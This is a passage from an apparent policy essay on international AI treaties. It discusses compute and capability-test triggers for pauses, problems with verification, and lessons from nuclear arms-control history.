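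The first trigger could also detect a dangerous model too late. Existing proposals for international thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 calculations, a ten-thousand-fold difference, and Scholefield and colleagues leave the number open. Whatever number states choose will go out of date. MIRI's researchers use an estimate that the calculations needed for a given ability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needed 5 × 10^26 calculations when negotiations began could be trained with about 10^25 after 43 months. Some researchers want the threshold reviewed at least once a year, and others want it reviewed every couple of months. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, and researchers disagree about whether the threshold should count that work.

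The second trigger is more open to dispute, because small changes in how testers phrase their questions can change a model's score. The UK institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Suppose a treaty required a pause once a model reached a 24-hour time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured range of 5 to 66 hours, so with a result like that, a worried government could cite the top of the range to call for a pause, and the developer's government could cite the bottom to oppose one.

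This problem is worse because institutes may get deep access only to models built in their own countries. The United States and China would then each have to accept the findings of the other country's institute on that country's models. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

Negotiators could settle some of these arguments beforehand by naming the test in the treaty and saying which end of the range counts. They could also make the first pause automatic but short, perhaps 60 days, so that a false alarm would be tolerable, and base any extension on further tests. These steps would save time only if the treaty were already in force when a model crossed the threshold.

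### How far the old cases carry over

All these comparisons assume that AI resembles the older technologies in the ways that matter. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found wide agreement about how the two technologies differ. She excluded works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory closely enough, so her sample probably leans towards people who find the comparison useful.

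Private companies develop most AI, which sets it apart from the nuclear cases more than from the others. Companies also made the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and the OPCW inspects private chemical plants. A treaty can regulate private companies, though usually only through national law.

A more serious difference is that software is easy to copy. Inspectors can seal a container of plutonium but not a model whose weights are already public. According to Hatz, specialists in controlling computing power admit that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on chips.

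Inspectors would have more to observe in the hardware. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs records and financial data, which can reveal shipments of chips, as the most feasible methods, followed by remote sensing, which can find data centres from their heat. On-site inspections are harder, and devices built into chips to report how owners use them are hardest and need more research. Chips give off no radiation, so a hidden store of them is harder to find than hidden uranium. Even so, Baker, one of the researchers whose work Hatz reviews, thinks checking AI could become about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early.

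AI is changing so fast that the old timetables are a poor guide to what inspectors will face, but they are still a useful guide to how long governments take. Parliaments still have to ratify treaties, and a new body still has to find money and train staff. AI's progress doesn't obviously speed up this work, unless fear makes governments act faster, as it did in 1986. Rival powers also need a common interest in restraint. Boudreaux, another researcher in the review, argues that the non-proliferation treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb.

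Hatz defends the comparison even where the technologies differ, because a nuclear policy that would fail for AI is still a useful lesson. In one of her examples, Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the wartime American bomb project despite its heavy security. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that a leading AI developer couldn't rely on secrecy to keep rivals far behind, and would have little time for safety work it had put off until the end.
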